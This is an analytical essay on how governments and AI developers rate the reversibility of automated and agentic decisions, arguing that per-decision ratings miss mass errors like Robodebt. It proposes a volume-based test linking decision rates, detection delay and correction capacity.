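Governments and AI companies rate how reversible automated decisions are, and some use the ratings to decide how much a system may do alone. A rating scheme can miss a problem like Robodebt if it rates each decision separately or doesn't account for how many decisions the system makes.

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider reversibility, among other factors, before adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to rate reversibility before launching an automated system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, treats it as a property of a delegated task. Anthropic's model Claude rated nearly a million actions by AI agents for *Measuring AI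 agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

| Scheme | What gets a reversibility rating | Where the number of decisions comes in |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The outcome of a type of AI system | Separate criteria, with no rule for combining them |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | The impacts of a decision that one system makes or supports | A reason to review the assessment more often |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A task | Not part of the definition |
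| Anthropic | A single action | Not part of the rating |

None of the four has a rule that lowers the reversibility rating as the number of decisions grows.

### The European Union's high-risk list

The AI Act places extra obligations on uses of AI listed in its Annex III. The Commission can add a use if it belongs to an area already on the list and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there. It must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system or are likely to, how severe the harm could be and whether it could affect many people, and whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available. The Commission can also remove a use, after considering the same criteria, if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it doesn't weaken protection overall.

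Rating reversibility separately from the number of people affected can badly understate the problem. Suppose two offices can each review 1,000 cases a day, and a flaw causes 360 wrong decisions in the first and 360,000 in the second. Each decision takes the same work to reverse, so an official who thinks about a single case will give both systems the same reversibility rating. She will see under the other criteria that the second flaw affects 1,000 times as many people. But in the waiting-time model, the second group waits a million times as long in total, 64.8 million case-days against about 65. The first office corrects all its decisions before the end of the day, while people at the second wait six months on average.

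The article partly avoids this problem with a blanket rule that an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The rule gives the right answer, without anyone having to estimate a backlog, for someone like Carlissa Caudill, who got her coverage back on paper but had gone two months without treatment.

The rule treats nearly every serious case the same way. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so the outcomes it is concerned about will usually fall under the rule. The reversibility criterion then can't distinguish a clinic with 50 patients from a national insurer. It has more effect when a mistake costs people only money, as most of the income apportionment errors in Australia did. Even then, a lawyer could argue that a long enough queue violates the right to an effective remedy, a fundamental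 right in EU law. The Commission could also ask whether the "technical solutions available" would work for everyone in time, but the article doesn't require it to.

It will be some time before anyone can see how the Commission weighs these criteria. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I.

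### Canada's four levels

Canada's directive links reversibility more directly to delegation. It covers systems, including simple rule-based software, that make or support federal decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. Before using one, a department must fill in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The levels in the 2023 text work as follows:

| Level | Typical impacts | Who may decide | Approval needed |
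|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, "reversible and brief" | The system alone | None |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, "irreversible and perpetual" | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would keep this scale but change Level I to "easily reversible, and brief". It would also add descriptions of the system's context and data to each level and require an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at the first two levels.

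Reversibility seems to have little effect on the score that determines the level, although these descriptions make it look decisive. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and each level covers about a quarter of that range. One question is about reversibility and has four possible answers, from "Reversible" to "Irreversible". In an assessment made with an older version, "Reversible" scored one point. If each worse answer adds one more point, "Irreversible" scores three points more than "Reversible", a difference of less than 2% of the maximum. That would move a system up a level only if it were already close to the top of its current one.

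Officials who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that has never worked out how to undo its decisions can therefore get the same score as one that has tested a method.

The number of decisions has even less influence. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), one question is about the proportion of clients subject to the system, but no risk question is about how many decisions it will make. A system covering all 400 clients of a small program falls in the top band, while one covering a million of the 5 million clients of a larger program falls in the bottom band.

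The secretariat suggests that departments review an assessment more often when volumes are high or the system affects many people. This could help them notice a problem sooner, but they may just give the same answers to the same questions each time.

### A reversible decision in an office with a backlog

Unlike most of the systems in the scandals, the model described in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* uses machine learning. It is for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. New information about a claim may require an officer to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 such recalculations a year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

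The department couldn't keep up, so it trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases where the model predicted no change and give officers more time for the rest. The department rated the impacts as reversible and brief, and the system received a Level I rating.

The rating is right for a single claim, since an officer can reopen it and recalculate. But the department lacks the staff to do these recalculations. If a flaw made the model wrongly close 50,000 claims, reversing those decisions would put all 50,000 back into the backlog that the model was meant to reduce.

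The form has a space for explaining the ratings for reversibility and duration. The department wrote there that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers prioritise important cases. These are reasons to use the model, but they don't explain how anyone would find and correct its mistakes.

Mistakes are likely even without an unexpected flaw. The department reports that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and that in the worst case, someone should have received a higher benefit. If the figure means that one in ten closed claims is wrong, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit, though some would be getting too much.

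The department did have useful safeguards. Staff would check a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and an officer would recalculate the benefit of anyone who inquired. The system would also record every recommendation and the model version that made it, so the department could list the affected claims if it later found a flaw. However, Level I did not require the department to tell people that an automated system was involved, so an underpaid claimant might have no reason to inquire.

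These safeguards didn't affect the reversibility rating. They counted toward a separate mitigation score, which reduces the total by 15% if a department gets at least 80% of the available points. There was no reduction in this case. A department with good logs and one with none can therefore give the same answer about reversibility, even though the first could repair a mass error much faster.

The model may still have been a good idea, because without it people who were owed money would have waited behind thousands whose benefit wasn't going to change. But the assessment doesn't show how long the department would need to undo a large number of wrong closures.

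A change in the 2024 draft would require departments to make sure that people's options for challenging a decision are "timely, effective, and easy to access". If this requirement still applies when 50,000 people challenge their decisions at once, a department has to plan for enough reviewers. But a department could also read it as applying only to the usual number of complaints.

### Rating a task

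Tomašev and colleagues consider a broader kind of delegation, in which people and AI agents hand tasks to one another. Reversibility is one of eleven characteristics they use to describe a task, along with others such as complexity, cost and how easily someone can verify the result. They define it as the degree to which people can undo the task's effects. They give making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation as examples of irreversible tasks, and drafting an email and flagging a database entry as examples of reversible ones.

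For irreversible tasks, some researchers recommend stricter "liability firebreaks", which limit how responsibility passes along a chain of agents, and a steeper "authority gradient", an aviation term for the gap in authority or experience between people working together. They also warn that a steep gradient can stop the junior party from questioning a bad instruction. An agent with less authority may therefore be less able to take an irreversible step by itself, but also less likely to object when told to take one.

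Whether a database flag is reversible depends on who reads it and what they do before anyone removes it. In Michigan, records that MiDAS marked as fraud led to penalties and seized tax refunds. A planner who assesses flagging and seizure as separate tasks could rate flagging as reversible, because a flag is easy to remove, and automate it without noticing that it triggers seizures.

The paper does discuss limited human capacity as "span of control", the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. For AI, this is the number of agents a human expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. This limit applies to supervising work as it happens. There is a similar limit on correcting past work, but the definition of reversibility doesn't include it.

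### Why 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks

The largest set of ratings comes from Anthropic, which took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude examined each call, with the instructions and conversation leading up to it, and estimated its risk, how independently the agent was acting, and whether a human was involved. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

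That is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic describes most of the activity as low-risk and reversible, which is probably right for single actions. But it warns that it had to analyse actions in isolation and couldn't reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

The percentage therefore depends partly on how many steps an agent takes. Suppose an agent makes 125 tool calls to decide a benefit claim. It reads documents, checks figures, drafts a letter and finally sends a refusal. If only the last call is irreversible, the share is

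$$\frac{1}{125} = 0.8\%$$

although every claim ends with an irreversible action. An agent that decided 8,000 claims this way would make a million calls and send 8,000 refusals. If a newer agent needed only 50 calls for each claim, the irreversible share would rise to 2% with no change in what happened to anyone.

Real agents do very different kinds of work, and nearly half the calls in the sample were for software engineering. Anthropic notes that its method gives extra weight to work with many steps, such as repeated edits to a file. This weighting also helps explain the contrast with Waghmare and Sufi's registry, where 21% of the tools are irreversible. The registry lists each tool once, while the sample includes every use, and an agent may read hundreds of files for each email it sends.

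Someone might be able to reverse any one of the actions in the other 99.2% of the sample, about 990,000 calls, but the study did not measure how many they could reverse together, or how soon. It also couldn't show which actions shared a flaw. Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged their risk, which is a step toward rating classes of actions. But two companies' agents can take similar actions under unrelated rules, and one faulty rule can lead to many different actions.

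Privacy rules kept Anthropic from checking the underlying data by hand, and some of the actions may have been simulations or tests. Claude sometimes wrongly classified calls as involving a human, so Anthropic treats its estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop as an upper limit. The sample comes from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents may now be doing quite different work.

In separate data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic therefore advises governments to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require human approval for every action.

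Letting an agent act without prior approval makes sense for a programmer who can watch it, stop it and restore the code. It works less well for a benefits agency, where stopping the agent prevents new wrong decisions but leaves the old ones in force. An organisation that no longer approves actions in advance depends more on its ability to reverse them afterward.

### The case for rating one decision at a time

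The European Union comes closest to rating a class of decisions. The Commission has to consider how widely people use a system, how many it could harm and how reversible the outcomes are, and it may consider these together. Canada's scheme assesses one system used for one purpose, which is very nearly a class of decisions, but its question about reversibility concerns the impacts of "the decision". The scheme probably has more practical influence over individual systems than the EU's rules do, because each department must publish its answers before launch and the result determines whether a human has to make the final decision.

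Rating decisions or actions one at a time is faster and easier to check than rating them together. When an agent is about to delete a file, a permission system can't wait for someone to estimate a backlog. To check a single rating, an engineer can take the action on a test copy of a database, try to undo it and compare the result with the original, but nobody can test in the same way whether an agency would correct 360,000 decisions in time.

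A rating for a whole class of decisions would also be easier to game than a rating for a single action, because it depends on forecasts. An agency seeking approval for the earlier system with 100,000 decisions a day could predict an error rate of 0.1% instead of 2%, and a detection delay of 30 days instead of 180. It would then expect 3,000 wrong decisions, which its staff could clear in three days rather than 360. Before launch, it would be hard to prove the forecast wrong. If the rules were stricter for large systems, the agency could also divide one system into ten smaller ones that all used the same model. Neither tactic would work on a rating for a single action, such as sending an email, because neither changes whether that action can be undone.

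Rating a single decision still takes judgment, as the Canadian assessment and Sufi's review both show. Such ratings are most useful for ruling out classes of decisions. If nobody can reverse a decision even when it is the only one waiting, nobody can reverse a million like it, so a planner can reject the whole class without any forecasts. A good rating for one decision doesn't show that many decisions of that class could be reversed together.

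## Judging reversibility before a class of decisions is delegated

Before delegating a class of decisions, an organisation needs to judge whether the class as a whole is reversible, while it can still limit the volume or improve its records. The test below is a synthesis that applies the waiting-time model to the lessons of Robodebt, MiDAS and the other cases. None of the existing rating schemes contains it.

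1. List every decision that a single flaw could make wrong.
2. Assume that there is such a flaw, and choose the share of decisions it affects.
3. Estimate how long the organisation would take to find the flaw and stop the system, how many cases a day it could then correct, how many later decisions would need correcting too, and how long the people affected could wait.
4. Work out whether the organisation could correct everything in that time. If it couldn't, it should make fewer decisions, improve one of the other figures or leave the decisions with people.

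The list in step 1 may cover more than one class of decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses one model to read payslips for both new claims and overpayment notices. These are separate classes because they have different purposes, but if the model misreads one employer's payslips, it will cause errors in both, and the same staff will have to correct them. The planner should therefore test the two classes together.

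Nobody knows in advance what share of decisions a flaw will affect. The error rate from tests is a poor guide because the organisation would have fixed any common flaw it found. The planner has to assume some figures, and past cases suggest including high ones. About 70% of the Robodebt debts relied on averaging, and income apportionment affected 63% of the debts in the Australian sample. A flaw that affects only people with an unusual kind of income might reach 2% of decisions.

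### How many decisions a day?

We can turn the test into a limit on the volume of decisions. As before, a system makes $r$ decisions a day, a flaw makes a share $p$ of them wrong, the organisation takes $D$ days to stop it, and staff can review $m$ cases a day. Let $T$ be the number of days after the stop during which corrections are still effective, so staff can review $mT$ cases in that time.

If the records show which decisions are wrong, there are $rpD$ cases to review, so the system passes the test when

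$$r \le \frac{mT}{pD}$$

If the records don't show this, staff have to open all $rD$ files, and the limit is

$$r \le \frac{mT}{D}$$

If a flaw affects 2% of decisions and takes 180 days to detect, and reviewers can check 1,000 cases a day and have 90 days to finish, the limit is 25,000 decisions a day when records identify the affected cases and 500 when they don't. Such records therefore allow fifty times the volume. The system in the earlier example makes 100,000 decisions a day, which exceeds both limits.

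The higher limit depends heavily on the share of decisions the flaw is assumed to affect. If that share is 10% instead of 2%, the limit drops to 5,000 a day, and at 50% it drops to 1,000. The lower limit stays at 500 whatever the share, since staff have to open every file.

Both limits fall when later decisions depend on earlier ones. If, for every two wrong decisions, the same staff must also correct one later decision, they have 1.5 times as much work, and a limit of 25,000 a day falls to about 16,700. If another organisation has to correct the later decisions, the planner also needs to know that organisation's capacity.

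Some deadlines run from the wrong decision rather than from when the system is stopped, as when someone loses health coverage in the middle of treatment. The same formula still works if $T$ is counted from each decision, staff handle the oldest cases first, and the detection delay is shorter than $T$. If the delay is $T$ or longer, the first cases have already passed their deadline when the system stops, no matter how few decisions it makes.

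Some people can't wait the full 90 days. If there are only a few, and staff can identify them and start with their cases, the limit doesn't have to change.

If one rule can correct every case, $m$ may be so large that the limit hardly matters. The organisation should show that the rule works on a copy of its data before relying on it.

Engineers have proposed something similar for repairing servers. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, which decides whether a repair proposed by AI needs human approval. Each type of repair gets a reversibility score $s$ between 0 and 1, based on 30 recovery records that people had labelled by hand. Restoring an earlier configuration scores 0.90 and restarting scores 0.10. GuardedAct then takes account of the repair's "blast radius" $B$, or how much it could affect:

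$$1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1-s)$$

Here $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration. A restart with a tenth of that radius scores 0.91, slightly better than a configuration change with the full radius. Blast radius can therefore outweigh the type of action. But the score only compares the available repairs with one another, so doubling every blast radius would leave every score unchanged. It also leaves out how many people are available to clean up.

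### Four classes compared

The table applies the test to four kinds of decision. All the numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that the organisation can list the wrong decisions.

| | Spam filtering | Code changes | Overpayment notices | Organ allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work to undo one | Seconds | Ten minutes | Two hours | Impossible after the transplant |
| **Place by single decision** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
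| Decisions a day | 10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share the flaw makes wrong | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Days to find and stop it | 2 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions by then | 20,000 | 1,200 | 18,000 | 36 |
| Corrections a day | All at once | 20 | 150 | None |
| Days needed to correct them | 1 | 60 | 120 | No number is enough |
| Days allowed | 7 | 14 | 90 | Not applicable |
| **Place by class** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

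Spam filtering still ranks first, although it involves by far the most decisions. The email provider still has the messages and can return all 20,000 to people's inboxes with one command. People also notice quickly when mail goes missing. A few will still get a message back too late, such as an invitation to an interview that took place the day before.

Code changes drop from second to third. Version control, which keeps every earlier version of a file, lets an engineer undo one recent change in minutes. But suppose an AI coding agent leaves out the same security check in 1,200 changes, and nobody notices for 60 days. By then, other engineers have built on many of these changes, so restoring the old text would break their work. If each repair takes an engineer a day, a team of 20 needs 60 days, and attackers may find the hole much sooner. Reverting a file also doesn't retract a release, as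 *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out. Coding agents could write the repairs much faster, and the company would then wait mainly for tests and for customers to install the new version.

Overpayment notices move up to second, mostly because people can wait longer for a refund than a company can leave a security hole open. They still fail the test, because forty officials who need two hours for each case can correct only 150 a day, so they would need 120 days and have 90. To pass, the agency would have to cut its notices from 1,000 a day to 750, and the software company would have to cut its changes from 1,000 to about 230.

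The order of these two classes could easily switch. If the agency took a year to find its flaw, it would need more than five times the days allowed, compared with about four times for the code changes, and the notices would again rank third. For comparison, Robodebt lasted more than four years.

Organ allocation stays last with only 20 decisions a day. Surgeons can't take back a transplanted kidney, although a patient the model wrongly passed over may live long enough to receive another one. A hospital might still have a good reason to use a model, such as evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, but the hospital can't count on undoing the mistakes the model makes.

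### Why waiting for evidence can make correction harder

In 1980, the British historian of science David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects most new technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains it as a conflict between the conditions for knowing about a technology's harms and those for controlling them. Early on, people know too little to regulate the technology well, because many of its effects appear only after it has spread. By the time they know enough, so much depends on it that changing it is difficult. In such cases, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and systems that are easy to control, and to keep other options open, though he accepted that this could be expensive.

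In a trial of automated decisions at 500 a day, a flaw that affects 1 in 10,000 turns up about once every 20 days, and people are unlikely to notice a pattern. At 100,000 decisions a day it turns up ten times daily, but by then the office may have let most of its caseworkers go. If it had 200 who could redo decisions and keeps 20, its reversal capacity falls by 90%, and so does the number of decisions it can safely delegate. An organisation that delegates to save on staff is therefore likely to reduce $m$ at the same time as it raises $r$.

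### Measures that keep decisions reversible

Shi and DiFranzo recommend planning for recovery before an AI agent starts work. Developers should label each class of action as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, based on its consequences and not just on whether someone can cancel the command. If recovery is impossible, they should add stronger checks beforehand.

Few developers publish plans for recovering from an agent's bad actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty of the documents clearly described how the agent used tools, but only 2 clearly described a way to recover from a bad action. Another 38 partially described one, for example by mentioning snapshots of files. The sample wasn't random, one person did the main coding, and companies may have plans they keep private. Shi and DiFranzo also ask who can repair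 an action and how soon, but not how many actions could be repaired at once.

An organisation can start small and expand in stages, as software companies do when they send an update to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the machines that crashed, it could have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, because the failure was obvious within minutes.

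Expanding in stages is less useful when a flaw takes a long time to show. Suppose an agency starts with 500 decisions a day and doubles that number every 30 days, but needs 180 days to find a flaw. It will have made 945,000 decisions by then, compared with 90,000 if it had stayed at 500 a day. Each stage has to last longer than the detection delay, or the agency will expand before it knows whether the previous stage went well.

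Another option is to delay when decisions take effect. If the system in the earlier example held every decision for 30 days, 60,000 of the 360,000 wrong ones would not yet have taken effect when the agency stopped the system. If better monitoring also cut the detection delay to less than 30 days, no wrong decisions would have taken effect.

An agency can hold a debt notice for a month at little cost, but someone waiting for a new benefit needs the money now. When the agency plans to end a benefit, it can keep paying during the delay. Some people will get a month of payments they weren't owed, but that is usually cheaper than finding and repaying everyone the agency wrongly cut off.

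Good records raise the limit from 500 to 25,000 decisions a day. An agency should keep what it needs to rerun each decision, the earlier state of the person's file, and a list of everyone who received the result. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists comparable records for AI agents that update themselves, including the previous configuration, the versions of connected tools and the steps needed to restore service. The scheme by Waghmare and Sufi sensibly requires that if a decision counts as restorable only because of a backup, the system must confirm that the backup exists before it acts, and otherwise treat the action as harder to reverse.

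Even a documented way of undoing something may fail. Waghmare and Sufi tested the standard method for undoing a saved change in Git, a version control program, and found that it did not restore everything if the user had been in the middle of merging two versions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore recommends testing the recovery procedure instead of just writing an instruction to restore the old version.

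A benefits agency could rehearse reversing decisions by choosing 1,000 old ones, treating them as wrong, and timing every step before the refund. Staff would have to actually trace the people and find their documents. If they finished 400 cases a day when the plan had assumed 1,000, the limit of 25,000 decisions a day would fall to 10,000.

Reserve staff can raise the limit again. An organisation that wants to make $r$ decisions a day needs a reversal capacity of

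$$m \ge \frac{rpD}{T}$$

For the system with 100,000 decisions a day, that means 4,000 reviews a day. If the agency can find flaws in 45 days instead of 180, it needs only 1,000 a day, so spending on detection may be cheaper than paying a larger reserve. The reserve staff can check random decisions until a flaw turns up. The agency also needs money for refunds, and could keep what it collects in a separate account until the time for appeals has passed.

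Finally, the organisation can divide the decisions among several models or keep some of them with people. Suppose four models each decide a quarter of the cases, and each has a different flaw, discovered at a different time. There are still 360,000 wrong decisions, but they arrive in four lots of 90,000. Because waiting grows with the square of the number of errors, each lot causes about 4 million case-days of waiting. The total is 16.2 million, a quarter of the original 64.8 million. The benefit disappears if all four models share a flaw, as the studies of correlated errors suggest they sometimes will.

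Dividing the cases at random among several models also helps to find flaws. If each model handles 25,000 claims on the first day, and three refuse 10% while the fourth refuses 12%, the difference will be clear that day, even before anyone knows which model is right. Random division would not have exposed Robodebt's averaging if every model had followed the same rule.

### A precedent in environmental law

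Environmental agencies have long had to deal with decisions that each do little harm. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under rules dating from 1978, they also had to consider cumulative impacts, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Schultz (2012), in *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, argues that Congress had always meant these impacts to be central to the analysis.

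The old rules applied the same idea to whole categories of actions. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, allowed agencies to exempt a category from environmental impact statements if its actions had no significant effect either individually or cumulatively. An official could not exempt a thousand small projects just because each was harmless alone. This requirement is close to the test for a class of automated decisions.

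The federal government has since abandoned most of these rules. The Council on Environmental Quality repealed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) records, and restored it in 2022, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In February 2025 the council removed all its NEPA regulations, and it made the removal final in January 2026. The statute still allows exemptions for categories of actions that normally have no significant effect, according to the council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

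The Supreme Court had also narrowed the reviews in its 2025 *Seven County* decision, which held that agencies should study the project in front of them and not separate projects, even foreseeable ones. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) notes that the court did not specifically address a project's cumulative effects. Some agencies have nevertheless stopped requiring or doing cumulative effects analysis. The Interior Department dropped its requirement in February 2026 (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*). In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission announced that it would stop too, and its chair called the work a waste of time and money (Anchondo and Farah, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, 2026).

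A law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026 cuts the time for challenging an environmental review in court from six years to 150 days. Courts can now only send a flawed review back for correction, and agencies must rewrite their procedures by June 1, 2027, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). A similar time limit would work badly for automated decisions. In the earlier example, the agency needs 180 days to notice its flaw, so the people it wronged first would lose their right to sue before anyone knew about the flaw.

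The retreat from cumulative analysis in environmental review is a warning that such tests can grow until officials stop using them. The Supreme Court complained that reviews had become ever longer and slower. But cumulative environmental analysis was harder to limit than a test for delegated decisions would be, because it covered other people's past, present and foreseeable actions as well as the agency's own. An agency that delegates decisions to a model can at least list the decisions the model will make.

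### When a limit does harm

Limits on automation leave more decisions with people, who may make more mistakes. Suppose caseworkers get 5% of decisions wrong and a model gets 2% wrong through ordinary, unrelated errors. If the agency limits the model to 25,000 of its 100,000 daily decisions, people make the other 75,000 and get 2,250 more wrong each day than the model would have. Over 180 days, this adds 405,000 mistakes. If a single flaw in the model makes another 2% of its decisions wrong over the same period, the limit prevents only 270,000 of the resulting mistakes.

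In this example, the limit increases the total number of mistakes even if the flaw is certain to occur. It reduces the total only if the gap between the human error rate and the model's ordinary error rate is smaller than $p$ times the chance of a flaw. If $p$ is 2% and the chance of a flaw is 50%, the gap has to be less than one percentage point.

Unrelated mistakes may be easier to reverse, because they come in steadily and staff can correct them as people complain. But people often don't complain, and patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024. An agency could therefore be right to exceed the limit if its caseworkers make many mistakes that nobody corrects. It should then admit that it probably couldn't undo a serious flaw in time, and work to raise the limit by keeping better records or detecting flaws faster.

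A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate the damage from an unknown flaw. Random checks make this less of a problem than it seems. If staff check $c$ decisions a day and need to see $k$ affected ones before they recognise a pattern, this takes about $k/(pc)$ days. In that time the system makes

$$rp \times \frac{k}{pc} = \frac{rk}{c}$$

wrong decisions, and $p$ drops out. A rarer flaw takes longer to find but does less damage each day. In the earlier example of random checks, about 7,000 people would therefore receive a wrong decision whether the flaw affected 1 case in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

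How common a flaw is matters again if the organisation is slow to act. If stopping the system takes 60 days after staff recognise the pattern, a flaw that affects 1 in 1,000 people harms another 6,000, and one that affects 1 in 50 harms another 120,000. The planner should therefore worry most about common flaws in organisations that find it hard to admit a mistake. All this still assumes that checkers can recognise a wrong decision.

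Organisations can also define a class of decisions so that it is judged reversible, for example by splitting one system into ten that share a model. Even systems with different models may rely on the same capacity for 1,000 reviews a day. An agency should therefore treat such systems as one unless it can show that a flaw in one would not affect the others and that each has its own reviewers.

Any limit on which uses of a model are tested together will be imperfect. Thousands of organisations may use the same underlying language model, and testing all their uses together would be impractical. *Seven County* gives US agencies freedom to draw what the court called a "manageable line" between projects. A regulator for automated decisions would need some of the same freedom, but it could require organisations to explain why they assess two uses of the same model separately.

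### What a clean record is worth

After two years without a serious flaw, managers will understandably want to expand, and their record provides some evidence in favor. If common flaws came to light at random at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in two years would be $e^{-2\lambda}$, which is 5% when $\lambda$ is about 1.5. Two years without a flaw are therefore good evidence against a rate of three a year, but they can't rule out one about every eight months.

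The number of decisions makes little difference. A million correct decisions show that the model handles the usual cases well, but they don't show what will happen when a tax form changes or a new group of people starts to apply. A record can also look clean because nobody has noticed a flaw.

More data doesn't help much if the people or software judging it are too optimistic. In simulations for *Evidence-Governed Adoption*, a simple rule for accepting updates let a harmful one through in 2,997 of 3,000 trials when the evaluator was most biased. The result was the same with samples of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000. The paper's stricter rule accepted no harmful updates in any trial, though it was much less likely to accept good ones with the smallest samples.

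A record is more useful when it includes small flaws that the organisation found and repaired. If the organisation stopped each of five flaws within 10 days and corrected every affected case within a month, its managers have some evidence about $D$ and $m$ and can raise the limit accordingly. If it has found no flaws, staff can put known mistakes into copies of real cases and measure how long the monitors take to find them. An agency that has had no known problems for two years but has never tried to reverse a thousand decisions knows very little about how many wrong decisions it could reverse.
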